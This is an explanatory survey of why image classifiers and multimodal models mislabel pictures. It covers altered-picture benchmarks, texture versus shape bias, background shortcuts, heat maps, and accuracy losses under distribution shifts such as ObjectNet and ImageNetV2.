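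| Subject | Alteration | Images | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | one extra leg | 273 | 2.12% |
| Car and shoe logos | changed points, circles, stripes or curves | 207 | 6.13% |
| Flags | one star or stripe more or fewer | 120 | 9.25% |
| Chess and xiangqi pieces | one piece missing or replaced | 144 | 26.25% |
| Game boards | one row or column more or fewer | 84 | 2.26% |
| Optical illusions | true answer reversed in half of them | 396 | 50.87% |
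| Patterned grids | one cell that breaks the pattern | 168 | 22.44% |

All five models named the subjects and counted their parts correctly on every unaltered picture. On the test set, their average accuracy over the seven subjects was 17.05 per cent. This overstates their ability, because the illusions came with yes-or-no questions, on which guessing scores 50 per cent. Without the illusions, the average is about 11 per cent. Across the whole set, 75.7 per cent of the answers would have been right for the familiar version (or, in the grids, for the surrounding pattern).

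Telling the models to answer only from what was visible raised average accuracy by only 1.87 points, and asking them to double-check raised it by only 2.70. Removing the background raised it much more, to 38.14 per cent, which suggests that the rest of the scene helped to trigger the usual answer. Printing the subject's name above the picture, for instance "Adidas" over the four-striped logo, lowered accuracy to 12.56 per cent.

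Poor counting does not explain the errors on the animals well, although multimodal models often miscount. The numbers were small, and 94 per cent of the wrong answers were the normal number of legs. Ordinary miscounting would have produced more threes and sixes. Moondream-2B, a much smaller model trained by its developers to count, was right on 74 per cent of the same animals. People counted the legs almost perfectly after looking for two seconds, but their scores on the whole benchmark ranged from about 45 to 96 per cent under time limits, so some of the other subjects were hard for people too.

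A newer test, *CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026), separates the two explanations more clearly. It uses 554 pairs of pictures that differ only in the number of some part, such as a rabbit with two ears and the same rabbit with four. Most of the numbers are small, and the 16 models tested had four answers to choose from. The models averaged 91.6 per cent accuracy on the normal pictures and 49.5 per cent on the altered ones, while people scored 98.9 and 97.5 per cent. In 77 per cent of their mistakes on altered pictures, the models gave the usual number. Claude Sonnet 5, released in June 2026, had the highest score on normal pictures (96.9 per cent) but scored 47.5 per cent on altered ones, slightly below the average.

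The models made more errors when parts were missing than when parts were added. They wrongly gave the usual number for about 65 per cent of the pictures with something removed, such as a three-legged animal, and for 22 to 36 per cent of those with something added. Replacing "parrot" with "animal" in the question made almost no difference, which suggests that the picture of the parrot triggered the error rather than its name in the question.

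The two studies disagree about the effect of model size. Among the open models Vo and colleagues tested, larger ones gave the usual answer more often, but in most of the newer families Alzahrani and colleagues tested, larger models did better. A larger model has probably learned more associations and also extracts more from the image, and the balance between these two effects may have shifted between generations.

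Scores on the original test have risen. GPT-5 reached 30.72 per cent, mostly because it was right 85 per cent of the time on chess pieces, though it was right on fewer than 5 per cent of the animals. A leaderboard from AnotherWrapper (2026) shows ByteDance's Seed 2.1 Pro at 83.6 per cent in October 2026, so the 2025 scores no longer describe the best models. It is harder to tell whether the underlying habit has gone, because training on one kind of altered picture can raise the score without fixing errors on other kinds. *Beyond Perception Errors* (2026) describes two small Qwen models that started at 0 per cent on Vo's animals. After training on simple computer-drawn birds and four-legged animals, they reached between 22 and 35 per cent, but they improved much less on the other subjects.

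A single model's accuracy also varies with the subject of the image. In *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026), GPT-5 was right on 85.1 per cent of altered industrial images but on only 15.1 per cent of altered pictures in a counting test, where nearly all its other answers were those expected for the unaltered picture. *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?* (2026) found the same pattern with classic optical illusions, as many models kept their answer after an edit had reversed the correct one.

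In most of these tests the model gets the animal or brand right and one detail wrong. But a detail can determine what an object should be called: a shoe with four stripes is not an Adidas shoe. Vo's yes-or-no questions, such as "Is this an animal with 4 legs?", came close to asking for a label. The five models answered them correctly for every unaltered picture but for only 25 per cent of the altered ones.

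### Information that does not reach the answer

A wrong answer could mean that the encoder missed the fifth leg, or that the information was lost later. To check, Vo and colleagues used linear probes to distinguish four-legged from five-legged mammals at three stages of LLaVA-OneVision-S. The probes were right 95.26 per cent of the time on the encoder's output, 91.24 per cent after the connecting layer and 89.08 per cent at the last layer of the language model. The model's own answers were right 49.71 per cent of the time, no better than guessing, because it answered "four" for nearly every five-legged animal.

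Evidence of the extra leg was therefore still present one step before the answer. But the probe had been trained on thousands of examples of this one distinction, while the model had to answer without any. The five-legged pictures had also been through an extra round of computer editing, and the probe may have detected traces of that as well as the leg. A comparison with plain rectangles avoids the editing problem. The probe distinguished four rectangles from five almost perfectly at every stage, while the full model scored 65.52 per cent. The model did better without a familiar animal to suggest an answer, but still not well, so weak counting explains part of the failure in this small model.

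Alzahrani and colleagues studied the question by measuring attention, the weights that set how much each patch contributes. In one model, the patches showing the counted parts received 35 per cent more attention before right answers than before wrong ones, and in another 20 per cent more. When the researchers artificially raised the weights on those patches, average accuracy across 14 models improved by 3.3 points. The gain confirms that the patches held some evidence the models had not been using. But the shortfall was more than 40 points, so either misdirected attention is at most part of the explanation, or this way of correcting it is crude.

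The same gap affects ordinary naming. *Why are Visually-Grounded Language Models Bad at Image Classification?* (2024) found that multimodal models such as GPT-4V and LLaVA did much worse on ImageNet than CLIP, even though many of them used CLIP as their encoder. The models contained the information needed for the label, but they could turn it into the right word only after enough training on that class. They were more accurate on classes that had appeared more often in training, and with enough examples they matched the best classifiers. In *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2025), Stephanie Fu and colleagues similarly argued that such models "overlook their visual representations".

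Specific and uncommon names are hard for these models, as we would expect if practice with each name matters this much. WorldVQA, a test from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 3,500 questions that require an exact name. According to the newsletter item *Seedance creates new movie-making interface*, Gemini 3 Pro came first with 47.4 per cent, and GPT-5.2 scored 28 per cent. Those models date from around the turn of 2026, and newer ones may well do better. The test counts "dog" as wrong when the question calls for the breed, so a low score can reflect vague names as well as false ones.

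### How the newest models do on easy questions

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google, 2026), the broadest recent check, has 544 questions that most people find easy, some in text alone and some with pictures. In one, the model must look at a picture of a group of coffee mugs and count those in front that have no steam rising from them. The questions come in sets of four close variants, and each set started from a question that at least one of five leading models got wrong at least once in four tries.

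The top five of the 18 models tested answered 96 to 98 per cent of the questions correctly on a single try. The researchers then counted a family as solved only if the model was right consistently, over repeated tries and across the variants. On this stricter measure the top five averaged 85.8 per cent, ranging from 80.5 to 92.4. The drop is partly arithmetic, since a model that is right 97 per cent of the time, with random errors, gets four answers in a row right only 89 per cent of the time. The stricter score is still more useful to anyone who wants to label thousands of images without checking them. Google's *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* reports significant progress on the test over the preceding six months.

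Errors in visual perception accounted for 73 per cent of the wrong answers. Extra reasoning before the answer helped much less with perception than with text, which agrees with *CounterCount*, where switching on reasoning in four models added only 3.8 points. The 73 per cent depends on the mix of questions, which the researchers chose because models had got similar ones wrong. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) sorted 8,573 failures by 24 models on a different set of visual puzzles and attributed 53 per cent to perception. Another 41 per cent involved things the picture only implied, such as objects hidden behind others, and 5 per cent were errors of logic.

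Other new tests find much larger gaps. *HumanSightBench* (2026) reports consistent weaknesses in models on 2,876 questions chosen to be easy for people. In *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026), the best of six leading models, GPT-5.5, solved 9 of 85 problems (10.6 per cent), while three people averaged 96.1 per cent. Those problems involve searching a crowded image piece by piece, for example to count its separate regions. A model usually has to do far less to name a single object in plain view.

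## Which parts of an image decide the label?

In a photograph of a cat, a network can use the animal's outline, fur and colours, and perhaps the sofa underneath it, as evidence for the label "cat". Training strengthens the network's reliance on whichever cues lower the loss. To find out which cues a trained network uses, researchers change the picture and check whether the label changes. They have most closely studied whether networks rely on an object's shape or its surface, and how much they depend on the background.

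### A cat with the skin of an elephant

Convolutional networks can label an image by its texture, the repeating pattern of a surface such as fur or scales, even when its shape points to a different label. Many researchers had assumed that these networks combine edges into parts and parts into whole shapes, and then recognise the shape. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) tested this assumption with pictures whose shape and texture conflicted, made by style transfer, in which a program repaints one image with the surface patterns of another. The best-known example has the outline of a cat and the wrinkled grey skin of an elephant. ResNet-50 gave "Indian elephant" a probability of 0.64, and none of its top three labels was a cat.

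The experiment combined 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds with 48 textures to make 1,280 pictures. The objects came from 16 everyday categories, such as bear, bottle and car. All four networks in the test had labelled the source images correctly, so they could recognise each cue when it appeared alone. Ten people saw the same pictures for a fraction of a second each and clicked on one of 16 icons. Their instructions said that there was no right or wrong answer. The score ignores answers that match neither cue:

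shape share = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

The shape share was 95.9 per cent for people and 22.1 per cent for ResNet-50. It ranged from 17.2 to 42.9 per cent for the other three networks.

One likely reason networks prefer texture is that most ImageNet photographs can be labelled without recognising whole shapes. Geirhos and colleagues report that BagNet, a variant of ResNet-50 that can use only patches of 9 by 9 pixels and cannot relate them to one another, still had a top-5 accuracy of 70.0 per cent. They then trained an ordinary ResNet-50 on a version of ImageNet in which a program had repainted every photograph in the style of a random painting. Texture no longer predicted the label, and the network's shape share rose to 81 per cent. The preference for texture therefore came from the training images rather than the design of the network.

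### Removing one cue at a time

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) raises three objections to this experiment. First, style transfer does not isolate texture. The "texture" of a chair came from a picture of many chairs, so it also carried their colours and recognisable pieces of their outlines. A network that answers "chair" may be responding to those pieces. Second, the texture filled the whole picture, including the background, while the shape occupied only part of it. ResNet-50 averages its features over all positions, so it received more evidence for the texture label. Third, the people in the experiment answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have steered them towards shape.

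In one control experiment, Geirhos and colleagues filled silhouettes with texture and left the background white. The networks preferred texture less strongly, which supports the objection about the background. In another, they told people to ignore the shape and choose the texture, but people still often chose the shape. That suggests a strong habit of relying on shape, though the icons may have contributed to those choices.

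Burgert and colleagues designed a test without any conflict between cues. They took 50 photographs from each of the 16 categories, weakened one cue at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. They disrupted overall shape by cutting each photograph into a three-by-three grid and shuffling the pieces. A six-by-six grid also breaks up local shape, such as the curve of an ear or a wheel. They suppressed texture with a bilateral filter, which smooths fine surface detail but keeps most strong edges, and removed colour by converting the photographs to greyscale. Each of 20 people saw one version of every photograph for 200 milliseconds and chose from a list of written names. The table gives accuracy on the altered photographs as a percentage of accuracy on the originals.

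| | Overall shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture suppressed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 94.9 | 64.7 | 92.5 | 96.9 |
| Vision transformer | 93.0 | 63.6 | 92.1 | 97.7 |
| CLIP | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

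The standard ResNet-50 kept 28 per cent of its accuracy when local shape was disrupted and 80 per cent when texture was suppressed, so on these figures it depends far more on local shape than on texture. With local shape disrupted, people kept 76 per cent of their accuracy, ConvNeXtV2, a newer convolutional network, kept 65 per cent, and a ResNet-50 with modern training kept 62 per cent. CLIP nearly matched people on every measure.

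However, the two treatments were not equally strong. When Burgert and colleagues measured them at almost the same settings, the filter left about 52 per cent of the texture in place, while six-by-six shuffling left only about 18 per cent of the shape. ResNet-50 may have lost more accuracy from shuffling partly because shuffling removed more of the shape than the filter removed of the texture. Comparisons within a column are safer because people and networks saw the same pictures, though the shuffled ones also contain false edges where the pieces meet. The researchers also chose most of the photographs because a ResNet-50 labelled them with high confidence, so the set may not represent ordinary photographs. The 28 per cent figure depends on a strict scoring rule that required the right category to have a probability above 0.5. If the highest-scoring category counts as the answer, the figure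 is 36 per cent.

Disrupting local shape reduced ResNet-50's accuracy more than suppressing texture did in 88 per cent of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. The network depended unusually little on local shape for classes such as zebras and spiders' webs, which makes sense given their distinctive patterns. The training images also matter. Networks that Burgert and colleagues trained on aerial and satellite pictures depended more on texture, and those they trained on medical images depended more on colour.

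### Preferring a cue is different from relying on it

A toy classifier shows how both sets of results can be true. Suppose that a cat's shape adds 4 to the logit for "cat" and its fur adds 5, that elephant skin adds 5 to the logit for "elephant", and that all other logits are 0. A cat-shaped object with elephant skin gets 4 for "cat" and 5 for "elephant", so the classifier always chooses the texture label and has a shape share of zero. An ordinary cat gets 9 for "cat". If a filter removes the fur pattern, "cat" still gets 4 and every other label gets 0. The classifier chooses the texture label in every conflict but doesn't rely on texture, because it can label the cat correctly from shape alone. It doesn't rely on shape either, because fur alone gives "cat" a logit of 5.

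The titles of the two papers contradict each other more than the experiments do. Geirhos and colleagues showed that when a strong texture conflicted with an object's shape, the networks of the time usually labelled the image by texture, whereas people nearly always labelled it by shape. This is relevant to objects whose surface doesn't match their shape, such as a cat-shaped cushion made of striped cloth. Burgert and colleagues showed that a standard ResNet-50 can usually name ordinary objects after much of their texture is removed, but seldom after their small parts are broken up. Both results are consistent with a network that depends mainly on small-scale patterns, and neither means that the network recognises objects by their whole outline. The distinction between texture and local shape is partly a matter of definition.

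The shape share has other faults. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, point out that a network that identifies 8 per cent of shapes and 2 per cent of textures has the same share, 80 per cent, as one that identifies 80 per cent of shapes and 20 per cent of textures. A network's share can also rise just because it has become worse at identifying textures. Limiting the answers to 16 categories also hides how unfamiliar these pictures are to a classifier. When Kim and colleagues allowed all 1,000 ImageNet labels, convolutional networks' top label matched the shape in 4 per cent of cases and the texture in 21 per cent, so most answers matched neither.

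Kim and colleagues' replacement test presents shape and texture in separate pictures and scores how high the network ranks the right label. On this test, ResNet-50's texture bias was 0.49, almost even between shape and texture, compared with 0.77 on the original pictures. But the researchers chose ten classes with distinctive shapes, such as clocks and hourglasses, and ten with distinctive textures, such as strawberries and brain coral, so the score does not show how the network would weigh a cat's outline against its fur. Their more useful finding is that networks that used both cues well also tended to be more accurate on ImageNet.

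### The same pieces in a different order

In ordinary photographs, the overall arrangement of parts is rarely the only evidence of what an object is. People and most networks lost little accuracy when pictures were cut into nine pieces and shuffled, because an ear or a wheel often survives inside one piece. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (Doshi, Konkle and colleagues, 2025) tests the use of arrangement with sets of 16 square pieces, made with an image generator, that form, for example, a wolf in one arrangement and an elephant in another. Both pictures contain the same pieces, so only the arrangement distinguishes the two animals. A network scores a point only if it labels both pictures correctly from nine categories, which would happen by chance about 1.2 per cent of the time.

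ResNet-50 scored 16.7 per cent on the anagrams. A vision transformer trained on ImageNet labels scored 23.6 per cent, while one of the same size from SigLIP, an image-text model, scored 77.8 per cent, although their ImageNet accuracies were nearly equal (76.4 and 75.0 per cent). The best of the 86 networks scored close to people. So the claim that machine vision ignores overall shape no longer holds in general, and ordinary accuracy cannot be used to tell which networks use it. Training on repainted photographs had greatly raised the shape share, but it hardly improved scores on the anagrams. It may have made networks less sensitive to texture without making them better at using whole shapes.

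### When the background predicts the label

A shortcut is a cue that predicts the label without being part of the object, like the lawn that became evidence for "bucket". Suppose a training set has 1,000 photographs of cows and 1,000 of camels, in these places:

| | On grass | On sand |
|---|---|---|
| Cows | 950 | 50 |
| Camels | 50 | 950 |

A program that ignores the animals and labels grass "cow" and sand "camel" is right on 1,900 of the 2,000 photographs, or 95 per cent, but it mislabels every cow on a beach.

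Real classifiers also use the animal's appearance, but they can still get the label wrong. If appearance and background are independent within each class, their log odds add. Grass counts ln(0.95/0.05), or about 2.94, towards "cow", and sand counts the same amount against it. Suppose the network can tell the animals apart by appearance 90 per cent of the time, so that a cow-like appearance adds ln(0.9/0.1), or about 2.20. A cow on sand then gets a total of about −0.75, which gives "cow" a probability of only 0.32. If appearance is right 98 per cent of the time, the total becomes about 0.95 and the probability rises to 0.72, so the network labels the animal "cow" even though the background has the same weight as before.

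Beery, Van Horn and Perona found the same problem in real photographs in *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (2018). A commercial labelling service gave "cow" a score of 0.99 for a cow in an alpine pasture, but its top labels for a cow on a beach included "water" and "beach" and not "cow". They ran a larger test with camera traps, which are fixed cameras that photograph passing animals automatically. A classifier trained at ten locations in the American Southwest mislabelled 19 per cent of new animal photographs from those locations and 41 per cent from nine other locations in the same region. Cropping the pictures to the animal reduced the errors to 8 and 20 per cent, but the error rate at the new locations was still more than double. The background cannot be the whole explanation, because lighting and camera angle also differed between locations.

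Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, separated the background from these other differences by cutting objects out and pasting them onto new backgrounds. They sorted ImageNet photographs into nine broad classes, such as dog, bird and vehicle. Networks trained on backgrounds alone were right about 40 to 50 per cent of the time, compared with 11 per cent for guessing. To measure how much ordinary networks depended on the background, the researchers pasted each object onto a background from its own class and then onto one from a random class. Both versions involve the same cutting and pasting, so a difference in accuracy should come from the background. Networks trained on ImageNet were 6 to 14 percentage points less accurate with the random backgrounds. The drop tended to be smaller for more accurate networks, as in the cow example. For 87.5 per cent of the objects, the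 researchers found a background that made a classifier return the background's class.

Other objects in the scene can mislead a network too. Quanta Magazine's *Machine Learning Confronts the Elephant in the Room* describes a 2018 experiment in which Amir Rosenfeld, Richard Zemel and John Tsotsos pasted an elephant into a picture of a living room. The network then labelled a chair as a couch and the elephant as a chair, and missed a cup it had found before. Some errors involved objects far from the elephant. Tsotsos explained that by the last layers, any feature in the picture can affect any output.

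### Do current models still depend on context?

Networks have improved a great deal since then, but in November 2026 *How Far Is Too Far?* (Bersch, Tran and Roig) found the same dependence in all 35 models it tested, including CLIP. The researchers removed the objects from 1,137 ImageNet photographs, filled the gaps, and pasted in objects that ranged from closely related to the original to completely unrelated. They measured relatedness by comparing class vectors, and averaged the results over ten classifiers. Accuracy fell steadily as object and background became less related, with a drop of 9 to 19 percentage points between the most and least related objects. The pasting itself may have affected accuracy, but the decline remained after the researchers allowed for the object's size and position and for visible seams.

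Six representative models correctly named the missing object from the empty background alone in 13.3 per cent of cases on average, even though there were 1,000 labels to choose from. When they were wrong, their label was often closely related to the correct one.

The result is limited because natural scenes caused most of the decline. In some scenes with buildings or furniture, unrelated objects were instead easier to recognise. The steady decline also depends on how the researchers measured relatedness. When they used distances from a dictionary-like database of word meanings, the curve had a different shape. A person's sense of which objects belong in a scene may therefore be a poor guide to which pictures a classifier will mislabel.

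Multimodal models also depend on context. In *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) collected 124 misleading cues from existing sets of questions about real photographs. In one example, a person is holding an umbrella in visible sunshine, and the model answers that the weather is rainy. None of the 15 models tested answered more than 37.9 per cent of the questions about the original photographs correctly, slightly below the 40.7 per cent expected from guessing. These figures do not estimate how often models fail in general, because Yang and colleagues started from questions that GPT-4o had answered wrongly. On new pictures generated with the same cues, a somewhat fairer test, OpenAI's o3 was right 50 per cent of the time, compared with 85 per cent on ordinary questions. Warning GPT-4o about misleading cues raised its accuracy on the original photographs from 16 to 42 per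 cent, so it could extract some of the needed evidence when warned.

*Seeing without Looking* (2026) reports a simpler test of six smaller, freely downloadable models. The researchers replaced the object that a question asked about with a different one, so the right answer was always "no", but the models answered "yes" in 27 to 63 per cent of cases. Both this test and that of Yang and colleagues predate the strongest models of late 2026, which may do better.

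### Finding the region that mattered

The experiments described so far measure averages over many pictures. To find out which parts of a single picture decided its label, researchers often make a heat map, which colours each region by its importance for a chosen label.

The most direct method is occlusion. Given a picture of a cow on grass, a program covers one small square with grey, runs the classifier again and records how much the score for "cow" falls. It repeats this for every region of the picture. If covering the cow's head barely changes the score but covering the grass halves it, the score depends heavily on the grass. This takes hundreds of runs for one picture. A faster method uses backpropagation to compute the gradient of the score with respect to each pixel value, which shows how much the score would change if that pixel changed slightly.

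Class activation mapping reuses the classifier's own last step. ResNet-50 averages each of its 2,048 final channels over a grid of 7 by 7 positions and then multiplies the averages by the class vector. The order of these two steps doesn't affect the result, so the program can multiply first and average afterwards:

M(p) = Σ_c w_c · A_c(p)

logit = (1/49) · Σ_p M(p) + b

Here A_c(p) is the value of channel c at position p, w_c is the weight of that channel for the chosen label, and b is the constant. The 49 values of M form the heat map, and their average plus b is the logit. For example, if 30 grassy positions each have the value 12, ten positions on the cow each have 5 and the rest have 0, the grassy positions contribute 360 of the total of 410, or 88 per cent. A popular extension called Grad-CAM takes its weights from gradients, so it also works for networks without this averaging step.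 It sets negative values to zero, so it does not show evidence against the label.

A heat map shows roughly where the evidence for a label was, but not what it was. Each of the 49 values covers a square of 32 by 32 pixels in the original picture but depends on a much larger area, because every convolutional layer mixes in information from further away. A bright spot on the cow can therefore include evidence from the grass around it. If the whole cow is bright, the network may have used its outline, hide or colour, or a pattern too faint for people to see.

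Occlusion has a different weakness, which is that it can miss two cues when either is sufficient for the label. Suppose that the head and the grass each add 5 to the logit for "cow", and the only other label has a logit of 0. The probability of "cow" is 0.99995. Covering either cue alone lowers it only to 0.993, so a map of these changes is almost blank, although covering both would lower it to 0.5. The network may also react to the grey square used to cover a cue, because such squares are unusual in photographs.

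In a vision transformer, the classifier normally compares the class vectors only with the class token, an extra list of numbers that collects information about the whole image. Bersch and colleagues also compared them with the list for each patch. In some mislabelled pictures, many patches matched the right object but the class token did not, so a map of the patches would show the object even though the final label was wrong. The right label was among the top five in 98.7 per cent of these cases. A rule that sometimes promoted the second-ranked label corrected 4,277 of them and made 456 correct labels wrong, though the researchers tuned the rule on the same pictures. In most of the extra errors on unrelated backgrounds, however, the patches showed little sign of the object.

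A heat map is therefore best used to form guesses, which a researcher can check by changing the picture. After Xiao and colleagues trained a network on objects with random backgrounds, heat maps of two example pictures highlighted more of the object than before. The better evidence is that, on pictures with randomly swapped backgrounds, this network was 17.3 percentage points more accurate than one trained on the original pictures.

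### Context is often good evidence

A classifier should not ignore everything outside the object, because the surroundings can help identify it. A small pale oval could be a bar of soap or a computer mouse, but a keyboard next to it makes clear that it is a mouse. In the test by Bersch and colleagues, moving objects from their natural surroundings to plain backgrounds lowered accuracy by 12 to 16 percentage points. Xiao and colleagues estimated that about 35 per cent of their pictures needed the background for a correct label, and their network trained on random backgrounds was less accurate on the original photographs. Yang and colleagues found the same tradeoff in a multimodal model. Training it on misleading cues raised its accuracy on new cues of that kind from 35 to 78 per cent but lowered its performance on ordinary questions by 14 per cent.

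People use context too. *Contextual inference from single objects in Vision-Language models* (2026) notes in its review of earlier work that people recognise objects better in coherent scenes than in scrambled ones. It also describes multimodal models that, when an object appeared in an unexpected scene, reported things that would normally belong there but were absent. People can presumably make this mistake as well, but someone who gets a good look at a cow on a beach will still call it a cow.

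Whether a background cue helps or harms depends on where someone uses the classifier. The weight of 2.94 for grass or sand was correct for the collection in which 95 per cent of cows stood on grass and 95 per cent of camels on sand. On a coast where both animals are equally common and both spend half their time on the beach, sand doesn't help to tell them apart, so its weight should be zero. If an animal on the beach looks like a cow, and appearance is 90 per cent reliable, the probability of "cow" should be 0.90. A classifier that keeps its old weights gives a probability of 0.32.

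## Why does a familiar object get the wrong label in a new pose, place or light?

A classifier trained on pictures of cows in pastures may later have to label cows on a beach. Researchers call this difference between the training images and the new ones a distribution shift, and they call the new images out-of-distribution. Besides the background, other conditions can change. A mug can lie on its side, the kitchen can be dark, rain can cover the lens, or the camera can move enough to shift the image by a pixel. The right label is still "mug", but the classifier's accuracy may fall by anywhere from a few percentage points to more than forty.

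### Why a good fit to one set of images guarantees so little

If the training and test images are random draws from one large pool, a classifier's accuracy on a big enough test set will be close to its accuracy on the whole pool. Statistics gives no such assurance about images from a different pool. Overall accuracy is an average over conditions, weighted by how common each condition is:

accuracy = Σ_c (share of images in condition c) × (accuracy in condition c)

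Suppose a classifier correctly labels 95 per cent of upright mugs and 40 per cent of tipped ones. If 98 per cent of the mugs in the test set are upright, its accuracy is 93.9 per cent. In a dishwasher-loading robot, 70 per cent of the mugs might be tipped, and the same classifier's accuracy would then be 56.5 per cent. The original test could hardly have revealed the problem, because mislabelling every tipped mug would have lowered its accuracy by only two percentage points.

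Accuracy can be very low in conditions that were rare in training because many different settings of the weights fit the training images about equally well. If nearly all the mugs in the training set stand upright, a network that detects "a handle to the side of a vertical wall" has about the same training loss as one that detects a mug at any angle. Their outputs differ only on the kinds of images that training hardly included, so training does little to favor the second network.

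The design of a convolutional network helps it recognize an object that has moved, but not one that has turned or is in dimmer light. A mug that moves sideways still produces much the same features in a new place, but a mug that turns produces different ones. For example, the edge filter described earlier, with columns of −1, 0 and 1, gives a total of 570 on a patch that is dark on the left and bright on the right. If the patch is turned by 90 degrees, so that its bottom row is bright, the products in each row cancel and the total is 0. Turning an object in three dimensions also reveals new surfaces. From above, a mug is a circle with a short bar attached, and rotating a side view can't produce that picture. If the room darkens until every pixel value is a quarter of what it was, the filter's total on the original patch falls from 570 to about 143, and later layers receive weaker evidence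 of the edge than they did in training.

### New photographs of the same kind

The mildest shift that researchers have studied comes from collecting the test photographs again. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, repeated the process that had produced ImageNet's validation set. They searched the same photo-sharing site, Flickr, for pictures uploaded in a similar period, because cars and mobile phones had since changed in appearance. They hired workers through the same online service and gave them the original instructions. The new set, ImageNetV2, has 10,000 images.

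Every model tested did worse on the new images, usually by 10 to 14 percentage points. The best model's accuracy fell from 82.9 to 72.2 per cent, and that of AlexNet, the 2012 contest winner, fell from 56.5 to 44.0. For the best model, the loss in top-5 accuracy equalled about five years of progress in the field.

Chance cannot explain this drop, since the margin of error for 10,000 images is about one point. Each point that models gained on the original validation images brought about 1.1 points on the new ones. This is evidence against the suspicion that researchers had spent years choosing designs that happened to suit the original images, because the newest models, which came after the most tuning, would then have gained little on the new images. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new photographs were slightly harder to classify. When they built a test set from only the easiest of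 the pictures they had collected, accuracies almost returned to their original levels. So a small difference in how people select photographs can change a classifier's accuracy by ten points, even if everyone follows the same written procedure.

Newer models lose less accuracy on the new images. *DINOv3* (2025) describes a vision transformer with nearly seven billion weights that learned from images without labels. With class vectors trained on ImageNet, it scored 88.4 per cent on the old images and 81.4 per cent on the new ones, a loss of seven points. *Perception Encoder* (2025) describes an image-text model that lost about five points, scoring 85.4 and 80.2 per cent without using ImageNet's labelled training images.

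### Household objects in odd positions

People usually photograph a chair when it is standing on its legs. Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) designed *ObjectNet* to remove such habits from the test images. They paid nearly 6,000 online workers to photograph things in their own homes. For each picture, software randomly picked one of four rooms, one of three camera angles and one of 50 rotations, and the worker's phone showed a box marking how the object should lie. A worker might have to photograph a hammer on a bed with its handle pointing at the camera. The researchers kept 50,000 pictures of 313 kinds of object, 113 of which are also ImageNet classes. In other respects the pictures are easier than ImageNet's, because the objects are near the centre and rarely hidden.

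Six leading classifiers from 2012 to 2018 scored 40 to 45 percentage points lower on these pictures than on the same classes in ImageNet. ResNet-152, a deeper relative of ResNet-50, labelled 29 per cent of the pictures correctly. It was right for 60 to 80 per cent of plungers and safety pins but fewer than 5 per cent of plates and pitchers. In a preliminary test, seven people had an accuracy of about 95 per cent.

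Training on some of the new pictures did not solve the problem. Retraining ResNet-152's last layer on eight ObjectNet pictures per class raised its accuracy by 10 points, compared with an average of about 37 points for the same number of examples on 11 other collections. With 64 pictures per class, its accuracy was still only 50 per cent. The embedding evidently did not separate the objects well when they were in unfamiliar positions.

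Barbu and colleagues also tried to measure the effect of each change separately. They found gaps between the best and worst settings of 15 points for the room, 20 for the rotation and 15 for the camera angle. Part of each gap must be due to chance, because they ranked the settings separately for each class before averaging, and a class has only about 40 pictures per room. With so few pictures, the best and worst of four rooms would typically differ by 10 to 15 points even if the room had no effect. This problem doesn't affect the overall drop, but it makes the gaps weak evidence of how much of that drop each change caused.

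The best recent scores are far higher. *Perception Encoder* reports 88.2 per cent on the 113 classes that ObjectNet shares with ImageNet, higher than its model's score on ImageNet itself. But choosing among 113 household objects is easier than choosing among ImageNet's 1,000 classes, which include many breeds of dog, so the result doesn't show that odd positions have become easier than normal ones. When the model had to choose among all 313 ObjectNet names, it scored 79.0 per cent. ObjectNet also has biases, as *A reanalysis and correction to ObjectNet* (2020) points out. It contains movable indoor objects of moderate size, so a high score is little help in predicting how a model will label an overturned lorry.

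### Turned objects and brief glances

Pictures made from three-dimensional computer models isolate the effect of pose, because a program can turn an object without changing anything else. *Strike (with) a Pose* (2018), by Michael Alcorn and colleagues, used such models to search for poses in which a classifier would mislabel an object. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) explains that the search used the network's weights and was not limited to small changes in pose. Such a search proves that these poses exist, but it doesn't measure how often a camera would capture one.

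*A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses* (Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues, 2025) tested networks and people on the same turned objects. The pictures showed computer models of 51 familiar things, such as a folding chair and a lawn mower, without any background. Each picture came with two possible names, so guessing would score 50 per cent. Some people could look for as long as they liked, and they took two seconds on average. In the timed tests, the picture appeared for 40 or 150 milliseconds, followed at once by a flickering pattern of coloured squares, which interrupts the brain's processing of the picture.

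| | Upright | Turned |
|---|---|---|
| People, unlimited time | 98.0% | 98.9% |
| People, 150 milliseconds | 98.0% | 88.4% |
| People, 40 milliseconds | 90.2% | 69.8% |
| Five image classifiers, average | 99.6% | 67.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100% | 97.7% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 84.8% |
| SigLIP | 98.0% | 84.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.1% | 62.5% |

If the classifiers guessed whenever they failed to recognise an object, some of those guesses would have been right, and their 67.1 per cent accuracy would mean they recognised only about a third of the turned objects. For one picture of a stretcher, all five classifiers chose "matchstick", perhaps because the stretcher's legs looked like matches. Three of the four people who saw that picture for 40 milliseconds chose correctly.

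Ollikka and colleagues chose their pictures in a way that made the test harder for networks than for people. They used another network, EfficientNet, to choose the poses and the wrong names, and it had mislabelled nearly half of the turned pictures. On the other half, the five classifiers were right 80.0 per cent of the time on average and people were almost always right, so the selection exaggerated the gap but did not create it. In an earlier study, EfficientNet failed on 14.5 per cent of randomly chosen poses, which is probably a better guide to how often a strong classifier of that generation would fail on a randomly turned object.

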